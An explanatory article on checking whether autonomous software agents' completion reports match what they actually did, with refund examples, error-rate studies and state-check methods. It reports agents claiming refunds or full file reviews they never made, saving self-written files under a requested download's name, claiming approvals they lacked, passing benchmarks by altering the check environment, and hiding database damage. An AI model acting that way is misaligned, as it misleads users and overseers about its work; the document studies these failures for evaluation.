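# Verifying and honestly reporting the outcomes of actions taken by autonomous software agents

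## What an agent's report of an outcome claims

A software agent is a language model that acts on other software over several steps to carry out a task, such as rebooking a flight, editing a code base or issuing a payment. When it stops, it writes a message to the person who asked for the work. Verifying that message means comparing it with evidence the agent did not write, such as a row in a database or the files on a disk. A wrong message can read exactly like a correct one, so the wording alone is little help in telling them apart.

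The model can act on a database or a bank only through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function and supply its arguments, for instance a refund function with a booking number and an amount. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on this loop in a small simulated airline. Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent can reach them only through 13 tools, six of which change the data. A second language model plays the customer. The environment state is the contents of the database at a given moment.

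Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) formalized the loop for the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench*. They divide the simulation's state into the world, which consists of the databases, and the history, which records every message, tool call and result. On each turn, the agent either calls a tool or sends a message. A tool call may change the databases and returns a result to the agent, while a message only adds to the history. An agent can therefore write "your refund has been processed" at any point, whether or not it has called the refund tool, and the message doesn't affect whether a refund exists.

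The full history of one run is called a trajectory, or transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, a transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

The customer in these simulations sees little besides the messages. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains for a similar setup, only the agent that made a tool call can see its result. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench are an exception, because the customer there has a simulated phone and can look at its status bar. Developers who delegate work to coding agents often choose to be in a similar position, handing off a task and coming back to a report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that this report is often the only account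 anyone reads before accepting the work. An agent that resumes the job in a later session also relies on what the earlier one wrote down, so a false statement can still cause errors after the original session ends.

### What "refunded" can mean

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer the reservation is updated, with a "refund of $686 processed to your card". The database has no record of it. Nothing crashes, and no error message reaches the customer, who waits for a refund that will not arrive.

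The word "refunded" in such a message can carry at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a refund request | A tool call in the trajectory, with the right booking, amount and card | The service rejects the request |
| The service accepted it | The result that came back from the tool | The service has only queued the refund |
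| The refund record changed | A fresh read of the database or the payment service's record | The record reads "pending", or the refund fails later |
| The money arrived | The customer's card or bank statement | The bank takes days, or sends the money back |

Real payment systems distinguish between these claims. According to *Understanding refund statuses*, from the payments company Stripe, the label "Refunded" means that Stripe has initiated the refund. It does not guarantee that the money has arrived, which should take five to ten business days. A refund can also stay "pending" because the merchant's Stripe balance is too low, and no money moves until the merchant fixes that. Some refunds are processed as reversals, where the original payment never appears on the customer's statement, so a customer looking for a line marked "refund" may find none even though nothing has gone wrong.

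The record behind those labels has a status field, and Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five values for it: pending, requires_action, succeeded, failed and canceled. Even "succeeded" doesn't guarantee that the customer has received the money. For bank transfers, it means that Stripe expects the money to arrive, according to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*. If the customer's bank returns the funds, the status goes back to requires_action, and a refund still in that state 45 days after its creation becomes "failed". Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a closed account or a problem with a card can also make a refund fail later. The bank then sends the money back to Stripe, which can take up to 30 days.

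An agent that reads "succeeded" and writes "the money is in your account" has overstated what it knows. It could instead write "The payment service has accepted your refund of $686, and it should reach you in five to ten business days," which the record can support. The airline agent in Advani's example went wrong earlier in the chain, at the refund record. A simulated airline has no bank behind it, so checking its database can show only whether the record changed. The simulation also combines two steps in the middle of the chain. In τ-bench, one function both answers the tool call and updates the database, whereas a real service can accept a request now and act on it later.

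### The outcome set against the report

Setting what happened against what the agent reported gives four cells. The entries use the refund.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeded** | True success: the refund is in the database and the agent reports it | Success reported as failure: the refund is there, but the agent tells the customer it did not go through |
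| **Task failed** | False success: no refund exists, but the agent reports one | Honest failure: no refund exists, and the agent tells the customer so |

The share of reports in each cell varies greatly between settings. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop computer tasks, of which it fully solved 290. It claimed success in 267 of those and also in 64 of the 71 failures. The other seven failures ended when the agent ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it, so the honest-failure cell is empty. *AutoformBench* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern when nine models wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof, then reported each problem solved or unsolved. Of 2,969 reports, ten were false successes and none called a solved problem unsolved. The Lean agents could compile their proofs before reporting,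 which probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

Agents also report successes as failures in other settings. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, required agents in the τ²-bench telecom tasks to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage the task had reached. Three recent models (gemini-3.8-flash, gpt-6-astra and claude-opus-5) chose the right tag 74–100% of the time in the middle of a task but only 48–64% of the time once it was complete, and every wrong tag at that point named an earlier stage. Wording may explain part of this, because some of the tasks end with a hand-off to a human, and a model could reasonably take "completed" to mean that the customer's problem is solved. The error can still cause harm. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund failed may dispute the charge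 with the bank, and Stripe warns that for some payment methods a refund and a dispute together can credit the customer twice.

Many runs fit none of the four cells, some because they have no report. Advani set aside 3,120 runs from AppWorld, a test suite of everyday app tasks such as email and shopping, because the agent stopped without recording any status, and 100 runs in *AutoformBench* lack a final report. Other reports are hard to classify. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs with two lists of phrases, one typical of completion ("all set") and one typical of failure or hand-off ("I cannot"), and 361 messages matched both lists or neither.

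A task can also be partly done. The desktop benchmark gives partial credit, but Kumar and colleagues count any score below 0.99 as a failure. If an agent does most of a task and then declares it finished, they count the result as a false success.

Refusals cause a different difficulty, because a refusal can be the correct outcome. The airline policy in τ-bench, for example, forbids changes to a basic economy ticket, so an agent that answers "I can't change this flight" has done the right thing. Anyone who fills in the table according to what the customer wanted rather than what the task required will put that answer in the wrong cell.

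Some outcomes, such as a pending refund, cannot be classified yet. For others, the evidence never becomes available. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected from coding sessions because the surviving records did not establish what state the work had been in.

### Success, accuracy and intent

People often fail to distinguish whether the task succeeded, whether the report is accurate, and whether the agent meant to mislead. The answers can differ for the same run.

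An agent that writes "this refund needs manual approval, and I can't issue it" has failed at the task but described the failure correctly. An agent can also complete the work and misreport it. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a coding agent created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. Passing a test doesn't show that the agent did everything correctly. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can leave their database in exactly the right final state and still have broken the rules, for example by issuing a return the customer never confirmed.

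Whether a report counts as inaccurate depends on what it is compared with. Advani compares the completion claim with the environment state. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares the final response with the agent's own transcript, so an agent overclaims if it reports having read a file that it never opened, even if its review is good. The two tests can disagree. If a faulty refund tool returns "success" but writes nothing, the agent's report matches its records and is still a false success. If the refund exists and the agent falsely adds that it double-checked the database, the task succeeded but the report contains an unfaithful claim, meaning a statement about the agent's own work that its records contradict or do not support.

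Smyth and colleagues also consider omissions. They asked agents to review sets of files, then sorted the runs that skipped some files by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed full coverage. They call the last two kinds of report misleading because a reader would come away with the wrong idea, even if no sentence is false. Their criterion is the report's effect on the reader, so applying it doesn't require inferring the agent's intent.

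Intent also depends on what the agent believed when it wrote the message. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made so that the listener will accept it. Under this definition, sincerely stating a false belief is inaccurate but not a lie. To find out what a model believes, they ask it the question three times in neutral terms, add indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent. This works for general facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. It is harder to apply to a refund from two minutes ago, because the model's only information about that refund is the trajectory, which by then also contains its own claim to have issued it.

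The $686 message could have come about in several ways. The agent may have forgotten that it never called the refund tool. It may have called the tool and misread the error it received. Or it may have understood the error and written the message anyway. The customer's message and the database would be the same in each case. Innocent mistakes certainly occur. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried to switch from a chat with one employee to a chat with another. The click failed and the screen still showed the first chat, but the agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent one man's password to the other.

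Passing doubts in an agent's written reasoning are poor proof that it believed it had failed. Kumar and colleagues found remarks about being stuck or needing a different approach in 59 of their 71 failures, but also in 131 of the 290 successes. In one failed desktop run, the agent wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then marked the task done. Even so, the researchers found no evidence of strategic deception. In the customer-service runs, Advani found that the model with the most false successes argued in its reasoning that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. If that text reflects what the model believed, the model was wrong but not lying.

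According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true, but where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition. Anyone with access to the database can still check a report's accuracy, because they can establish that the refund is missing without knowing what the agent believed. Intent matters later, when someone has to choose a remedy. Clearer tool results would help an agent that misreads errors but would do little for one that reads them correctly and misreports them.

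### Measures of agreement and error

A verifier is a program or model that decides from evidence whether a task succeeded. Its false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it passes as successes. Its precision is the share of the runs it passes that did succeed. The two can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose someone had used the desktop agent's own completion claims as the verifier in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. It would have passed 64 of the 71 failures, a false positive rate of 90%. Its precision would have been 267 out of 331, or 80.7%, which sounds respectable until one notices that 80.3% of all the runs succeeded anyway. A completion claim from that agent told the reader almost nothing. (Detectors that hunt for failures usually reverse the convention, so that their false alarm is a good run wrongly flagged.)

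Some verifiers give a score instead of a verdict. For these verifiers, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

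Cohen's kappa measures how far two people, or a person and a program, agree beyond what chance would produce. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Suppose two annotators each label 900 of 1,000 reports accurate, and they give the same label to 910 of the 1,000. They would be expected to agree on 820 by chance, so kappa is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or only 0.5 despite 91% agreement. Advani checked the phrase lists against human labels on 200 failed runs, which the lists had classified as false successes and honest failures in equal numbers. Raw agreement was 91.5% and kappa was 0.86.

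## How often completion reports are wrong, and in what ways

Published error rates for agents' completion reports range from about 2% to more than 80%. Researchers have counted different things, in tasks of very different difficulty. A rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of failures, of success claims or of all runs.

### Shares of failures and shares of claims

Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, acted as airline, retail and telecom agents. In 1,730 of the runs, the final environment state did not match what the task required. Advani used phrase lists to sort the closing messages of those failed runs into 616 false claims of success, 753 honest reports of failure and 361 ambiguous cases.

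| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The share of failures falsely reported as successes varied as much between models as between domains. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it acts. Its reasoning in those runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models, so longer reasoning does not guarantee a more accurate report.

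The labelling rule is crude because it matches only set phrases and ignores which action the message describes. If a customer asks for three changes and the agent makes two and accurately reports those two as done, the run still counts as a false success. An agent that stops to ask "shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, even though it hasn't admitted failing. The human check of the labels doesn't rule out such cases, because the annotators classified the agent's closing behavior and did not compare each statement with the database.

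A customer who reads that a refund has gone through needs to know how often such messages are false, which also depends on the 8,146 successful runs. If the agents claimed success in all of those runs, they made 8,762 success claims, of which 616 (about 7%) were false. By comparison, 36% of failures were false successes. Telecom lowers the share of success claims that were false, which is about 12% (601 of 5,139) for airline and retail alone.

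The gap between the share of failures reported as successes and the share of success claims that are false depends on how often an agent fails. If an agent fails a share *f* of its tasks, claims success in a share *c* of those failures and always claims its real successes, then *fc* / (*fc* + 1 − *f*) of its success claims are false. In Advani's data *f* is 17.5% and *c* is 35.6%, which gives 7%. If an agent with the same *c* failed half its tasks, 26% of its success claims would be false.

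Advani's second dataset comes from agents that failed much more often. In AppWorld, the suite of everyday app tasks, an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so its claim needs no interpretation. These runs used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). The agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. Across all their runs they wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success claims were false. Both percentages cover only two of the four agent designs in the dataset. Advani excluded the other two because their agents wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

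Much newer models show the same gap. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control simulated robot arms through tool calls in 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or inserting a graphics card. Each agent decided when it was finished, and a separate program scored the result. Claude claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%. Most of their completion claims were still true, because both agents succeeded about 70% of the time. Of Claude's completion claims, 26.0% were false, compared with 21.8% of GPT-6 Astra's.

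### Whether a second observer helps

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures in Advani's data were false successes. Advani suggests the number may be low because the customer can look at the simulated phone and so check the agent's work independently. This is plausible, since if an agent announces too early that the connection is fixed, the customer can reply that it isn't, and the agent can then try something else or openly give up.

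One unusual domain can't establish this, and Advani doesn't claim it does. Telecom tasks involve troubleshooting a device, while airline and retail tasks mostly involve changing records, so the conversations end differently. The labelling rule may also account for some of the 79%. Some telecom tasks end with a hand-off to a human, and the list of failure phrases includes transfers to a human agent, so a failed run that ends in a transfer tends to count as honest even if the agent should have fixed the problem itself.

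Coding gives some reason to doubt that the ability to check is enough. Developers can usually run the code they receive, but more than a third of the real coding reports that Yang and colleagues examined contained an unfaithful claim. Timing may explain the difference, since the telecom customer tries the phone before the agent's last message, while a developer often tries the code only after reading the report. Advani calls for tests in more environments where the user can verify the state. A cleaner test would give the same airline tasks to two groups of simulated customers, only one of which could look up the booking.

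### Partial reviews presented as complete

An agent can also produce a useful result but misstate how much work it did. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure this with five file-review jobs: planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. They ran eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files for every job fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

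The scoring was generous, since an agent got credit for a whole file if a single line unique to that file appeared in its tool results. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, or about 55% of all runs. If the agents also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they missed no file, then 409 of 775 such claims were false, slightly more than half, compared with 7% in the customer-service runs.

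Grok-4.6 would rank as the most honest model if only explicit false claims counted, but well behind Claude Opus 5 if unmentioned gaps counted too. Grok falsely claimed a complete review in eight runs, the lowest share of any model, and left the gap unmentioned in another 54. Opus never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs.

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files to see whether these misreports had consequences. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed the most, 76.8%, though a user who reads such an admission at least knows that some files still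 need checking. Their miss rate was high partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The mix of jobs could also affect the comparison between 58.2% and 32.4%, so the 1.8-fold difference is approximate.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to delegate parts of the review to subagents (additional agents that the main one can start) or to do everything themselves. Delegation increased the share of runs that covered every file, but it did not make the models more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. Depending on the model, 83–100% of the incomplete reviews with delegation did not mention the gap.

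These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. An agent asked to review three short files would probably do much better.

### What goes wrong in real coding reports

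Evidence from ordinary work does not depend on tasks that researchers designed to be hard. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They took at most one report from each session, which left 435 after they excluded reports that were out of scope. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went identifiably beyond them, so a missing test alone was not enough.

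By that standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues later tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and their accuracy figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of errors agents make, Yang and colleagues used a different collection, from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues had searched 20,574 real coding sessions for that paper and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Yang and colleagues took cases from these misreporting episodes in which the agent admitted or corrected the error when challenged. They could classify 339 claims, which they sorted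 into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

Overstated task success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the user's pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project, still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded its work to the project's main repository instead of the branch in the contributor's own copy that the pull request drew on, so it had not delivered the work as requested.

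Misreported observations make up 13.3%. One agent ran a code-checking tool, filtered the output down to a line recording that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". That line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error.

In another 8.3%, the agent attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent uploaded a fix and then described the live service as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the previous version because the new one had not started.

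Faulty technical explanations make up the remaining 12.4%. In one case, an agent was investigating why an audio program produced no sound. It had a suggestion that one component might not be receiving any audio, but it reported as fact that the component carries no audio data and causes complete silence. The agent had observed nothing that pointed to that component in particular.

The shares describe errors that a user noticed and an agent then conceded, so they may not hold for all errors. Users can easily refute "done" when the pull request still shows conflicts, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation of a bug that has since disappeared. Wrong explanations could therefore make up much more than 12.4% of the errors nobody caught. Leaving out the 56 claims with inadequate records also skews the shares toward well-documented errors.

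Users may miss many inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues found about 3,600 misreporting episodes, so at most 18% of their sessions contained one, while Yang and colleagues searched reports for unfaithful claims and found them in 37%. The two samples overlap only partly and the methods differ, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

In the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues traced, handling an error the user had caught took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but agent time exceeded 32 minutes in a tenth of cases. Agent time covers the agent's responses and tool use, including waits, but not the time users spent reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that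 raised the first objection, the figure was still 30.71%. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about software that didn't work rather than the agent's report.

Tang and colleagues also found that between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. This growth is hard to interpret because misreporting is more common when developers work from a command line than when they work in a code editor, and the command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. When they analyzed the two kinds of session separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

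### Broken tools and false confirmations

Some researchers have deliberately interfered with the agent's environment. Such experiments are less useful for estimating how often errors occur in practice, but they make clear what the agent could have known.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The title comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their formal definition of deception covers any case in which a reader of the final report would judge the task a success but a reader of the full trajectory would judge it a failure. It doesn't mention a wish to deceive.

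| What went wrong | What counted as misleading | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool did not work | The agent gave an answer without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | The agent gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | The agent used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
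| There was no download tool | The agent did not report the failed download | 72.0% |
| The file to download did not exist | The agent did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

In the download tasks, some agents wrote a document themselves and saved it under the name of the file they should have downloaded, without any hint, in the document or elsewhere, that the contents were synthetic. This happened in 22.3% of runs without a download tool and in 45.0% of runs where the file did not exist. GPT-5 never did this when the file didn't exist, but it did so in 72.5% of runs without a download tool.

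Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the models with high rates of misleading reports. Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice among several options. Removing that requirement cut the rate from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for the other two. A format that leaves no room to report an unopened file seems to encourage agents to give some other answer. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report any problems also lowered the rates, from 64–83% to 25–50%.

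Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 web-browsing tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with an added complication such as a temporary error, a decoy record or a misleading "Saved" message. A competent user could detect and work around every complication. They tested six agents that read web pages as text and ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored each run on the data the website stored.

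The complications lowered the agents' pass rates by 22.9 percentage points on average. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified, the agent ended the run itself even though a required change was missing. Depending on the model, 54–85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. Yin and colleagues count ending a run as declaring it finished, whatever the agent wrote, so the figure would probably be lower if they had counted only explicit claims of success.

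One complication resembles the faulty refund tool that returns "success" and writes nothing. A web server normally answers a request with a status code, and 200 means the request succeeded. Yin and colleagues intercepted some requests and returned a forged 200 while leaving the stored data unchanged. The agents failed 70% of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received the forged confirmation and declared the task finished without going back to the order page to check the status, which would have exposed the forgery. The same model completed the task on the normal website.

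People handled the complications better than the agents did. On a subset of 140 tasks, the complications reduced human pass rates on a first attempt by 10 points. On altered tasks where success depended mainly on checking the result afterwards, people passed 85% of those in the subset, while the six agents passed between 20% and 41% of those in the full set.

### How the errors arise

In the case of the return that never happened, the agent failed to look again after acting, which Bai and colleagues found to be common among the robot agents. In the false completion claims they analyzed, Claude had made no further observation before the claim in 69.7% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 92.1%. But looking again would not always have been enough, because the agents often already had evidence of failure when they declared success. When a fresh copy of a model was shown only the final camera images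 that the agent had already received, it recognized 70.2% of Claude's failures and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's.

Other reports are wrong because the agent took a genuine edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. Yang and colleagues put 56 of their 339 claims in this group. In one case, an agent trying to repair a database with missing tables added instructions to create them and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. After a restart, the user saw the same errors, because the routine that was supposed to run the instructions discarded all of them when it found that each block began with a comment. Another agent checked that a plugin would start by running it against a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

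Some agents report success without attempting the change they were asked to make. Advani found that false successes in AppWorld were typically runs where the agent repeatedly read data, such as a list of payments or favorite songs, and then recorded "success" without making a call that would have changed anything.

Agents also report a whole task as complete when they have done only part of it. One coding agent, asked to replace text boxes with drop-down menus, updated a form and reported that all the changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still used text boxes. Claims like this, where the agent had overlooked a required part, were the largest group in the taxonomy, with 110 of the 339. In OverclaimBench's file reviews, Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read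 nearly all of it. If these claims were honest misjudgments of how much the agents had read, one would expect them to be rarer when more was left unread.

Most of these explanations come from interpreting logs, and it is often unclear from a log why an agent wrote what it did. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in about half of the misreporting episodes. Experiments that changed the agents' instructions or feedback are more informative. Explicit instructions to report problems substantially reduced concealment in the tests by Guo and colleagues, which means that those agents could often recognize the failure and had not been reporting it. But when Bai and colleagues automatically told the robot agents whether each grasp or placement had worked, the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent that knows each step succeeded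 may still not know whether the whole task did. Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards the appearance of completion, because a report that admits a gap may score worse than one that doesn't.

### Why the rates are not comparable

| Source | Share of what | What counts as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | 1,730 failed runs | A completion phrase in the last message | 36% |
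| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed runs with a status | The status "success" | 76% |
| Bai and colleagues | Failed robot episodes | The agent declares completion | 71–82% |
| Yin and colleagues | Runs the agent declared finished on altered websites | The stored data fails the check | 54–85% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about the gap | 80% |
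| Guo and colleagues | Tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove | The agent hides the obstacle | 54–76% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 real coding reports | At least one unfaithful claim | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | The agent misreported its work | 23% |

The studies differ most in their denominators. Guo and colleagues made every task impossible to complete as instructed, so their rates cannot show how often a success claim is false in normal use, where most tasks may succeed. Yang and colleagues included both successful and unsuccessful work. They counted a report as wrong if any claim in it was wrong, so longer reports had more chances to be counted as wrong. An agent that fixed a bug correctly but misstated the number of files it changed would add to their 37% but not to Advani's 36%, so the similarity between the two figures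 is a coincidence.

Reported error rates also depend on how serious an error must be to count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions and estimates that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In some cases, the agent falsely claimed to have a reviewing agent's approval. Yang and colleagues also studied real coding sessions and got a figure almost 20 times as high. They counted minor errors, such as a wrong total in a to-do list, as well as serious ones, such as a fix that never reached the user, so both figures could be right even for the same set of sessions.

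The models and their surrounding software differ too. The AppWorld results come from models of the GPT-4 generation and the robot results from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, yet the agents claimed success in a similar share of their failures. The newer agents were doing a different and in some ways harder job, so this similarity doesn't show that models have failed to improve. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same tasks with the same surrounding software, and counting false claims by the same rule.

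## Checking the state of the system after the action

The surest way to find out whether the $686 refund exists is to look in the airline's database. A state check automates this step. After the agent stops, a program reads the environment state and compares it with what the task required. Several of the false-success rates above depend on such checks, because researchers can call a completion claim false only if they know what the agent changed.

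For the refund, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Before the run, the tester writes down what must be true at the end, for example that the database holds a refund of $686 to the customer's card.
2. The tester keeps this condition where the agent cannot read it, so that the agent has to do the task and can't aim at the test.
3. A program saves a copy of the database.
4. The agent talks to the customer, calls its tools and stops.
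5. The program reads the database again, through a connection that the agent cannot use or alter.
6. It compares the new contents with the saved copy and the condition.
7. It stores the agent's closing message beside the result, as a claim to be scored.

Without the saved copy, the program could mistake last month's refund for today's. The separate connection matters because an agent that can alter the check can pass without doing the work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checks ran inside a software environment that the agent could modify, and accepted any output from it. Agents can fake their own messages even more easily, so when the messages and the database disagree, Zhang and colleagues rely on the database.

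In one person's small test of browser agents, two models each attempted four simple tasks 20 times, and the tester compared the final page with a condition fixed beforehand. The agents failed but reported success in 91 of the 160 runs, and they never reported a failure. Nobody else has repeated the test. Two tasks that the agents almost always failed accounted for 77 of the 91 runs, so an unclear instruction or a faulty condition could explain much of the total. In separate runs, a third model sometimes logged in to the website, clicked "Logout" and then reported a successful login. A check that stopped at the first sign of success would have passed those runs, so the program should wait until the agent has finished.

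### What must change and what must not

A full success condition has two parts. The postcondition states what must be true after the action, and the frame condition states what must not have changed. Let *S*₀ be the set of all rows in the database before the run and *S*₁ the set afterwards, counting an edited row as an old row removed and a new one added. For the refund:

- Postcondition: *S*₁ contains a refund row *r* that is not in *S*₀, with the right booking number, the amount $686 and the customer's card.
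- Frame condition: *S*₁ = *S*₀ ∪ {*r*}, so apart from *r* the database is exactly as it was.

The run passes only if both the postcondition and the frame condition hold. An agent fails the postcondition if it announces a refund without issuing one or refunds the wrong card. It meets the postcondition but fails the frame condition if it issues the refund twice, which leaves a second new row in *S*₁, or if it refunds the right amount but also cancels the customer's return flight.

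In a real system, a genuine refund may also change the booking's status and add a line to an audit log. The tester has to list those changes in the postcondition or leave those fields out of the comparison. Correct runs will fail if the tester forgets one, and the check will miss damage if too many fields are excluded.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, used a partial frame condition, which takes less work to check than a full one. They gave small open-weight models maintenance jobs on a simulated shop's databases, marked every 50th record in the live data as protected, and counted the protected records that the agents destroyed. They identified each protected record by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its original fields, so a task that legitimately added a field didn't count as damage. This sampling catches mass deletions but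 would usually miss the loss of a single record.

Checking only a postcondition can miss damage. In 15 trials on the database engine Valkey, agents destroyed protected records with a command that empties every database on the server. Checking only that the unwanted test data was gone would not have detected this loss. The agents' reports did not reliably reveal damage either. In at least a fifth of the trials where agents did damage, they wrote no usable report, usually because they had used up their turns. At least 4% of the reports they did write in those trials omitted or denied the damage.

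### How benchmarks compare states

In τ-bench, a person annotates each task with the changes that a correct agent would make. *UniACE* (2026), a framework that reimplements the benchmark, replays the annotated actions to build the correct final state, then compares it with the one the agent left. Yao and colleagues require the two databases to be identical, which tests the postcondition and the frame condition together. In one retail task, the agent passes only if the return of a particular water bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts the customer wanted to know.

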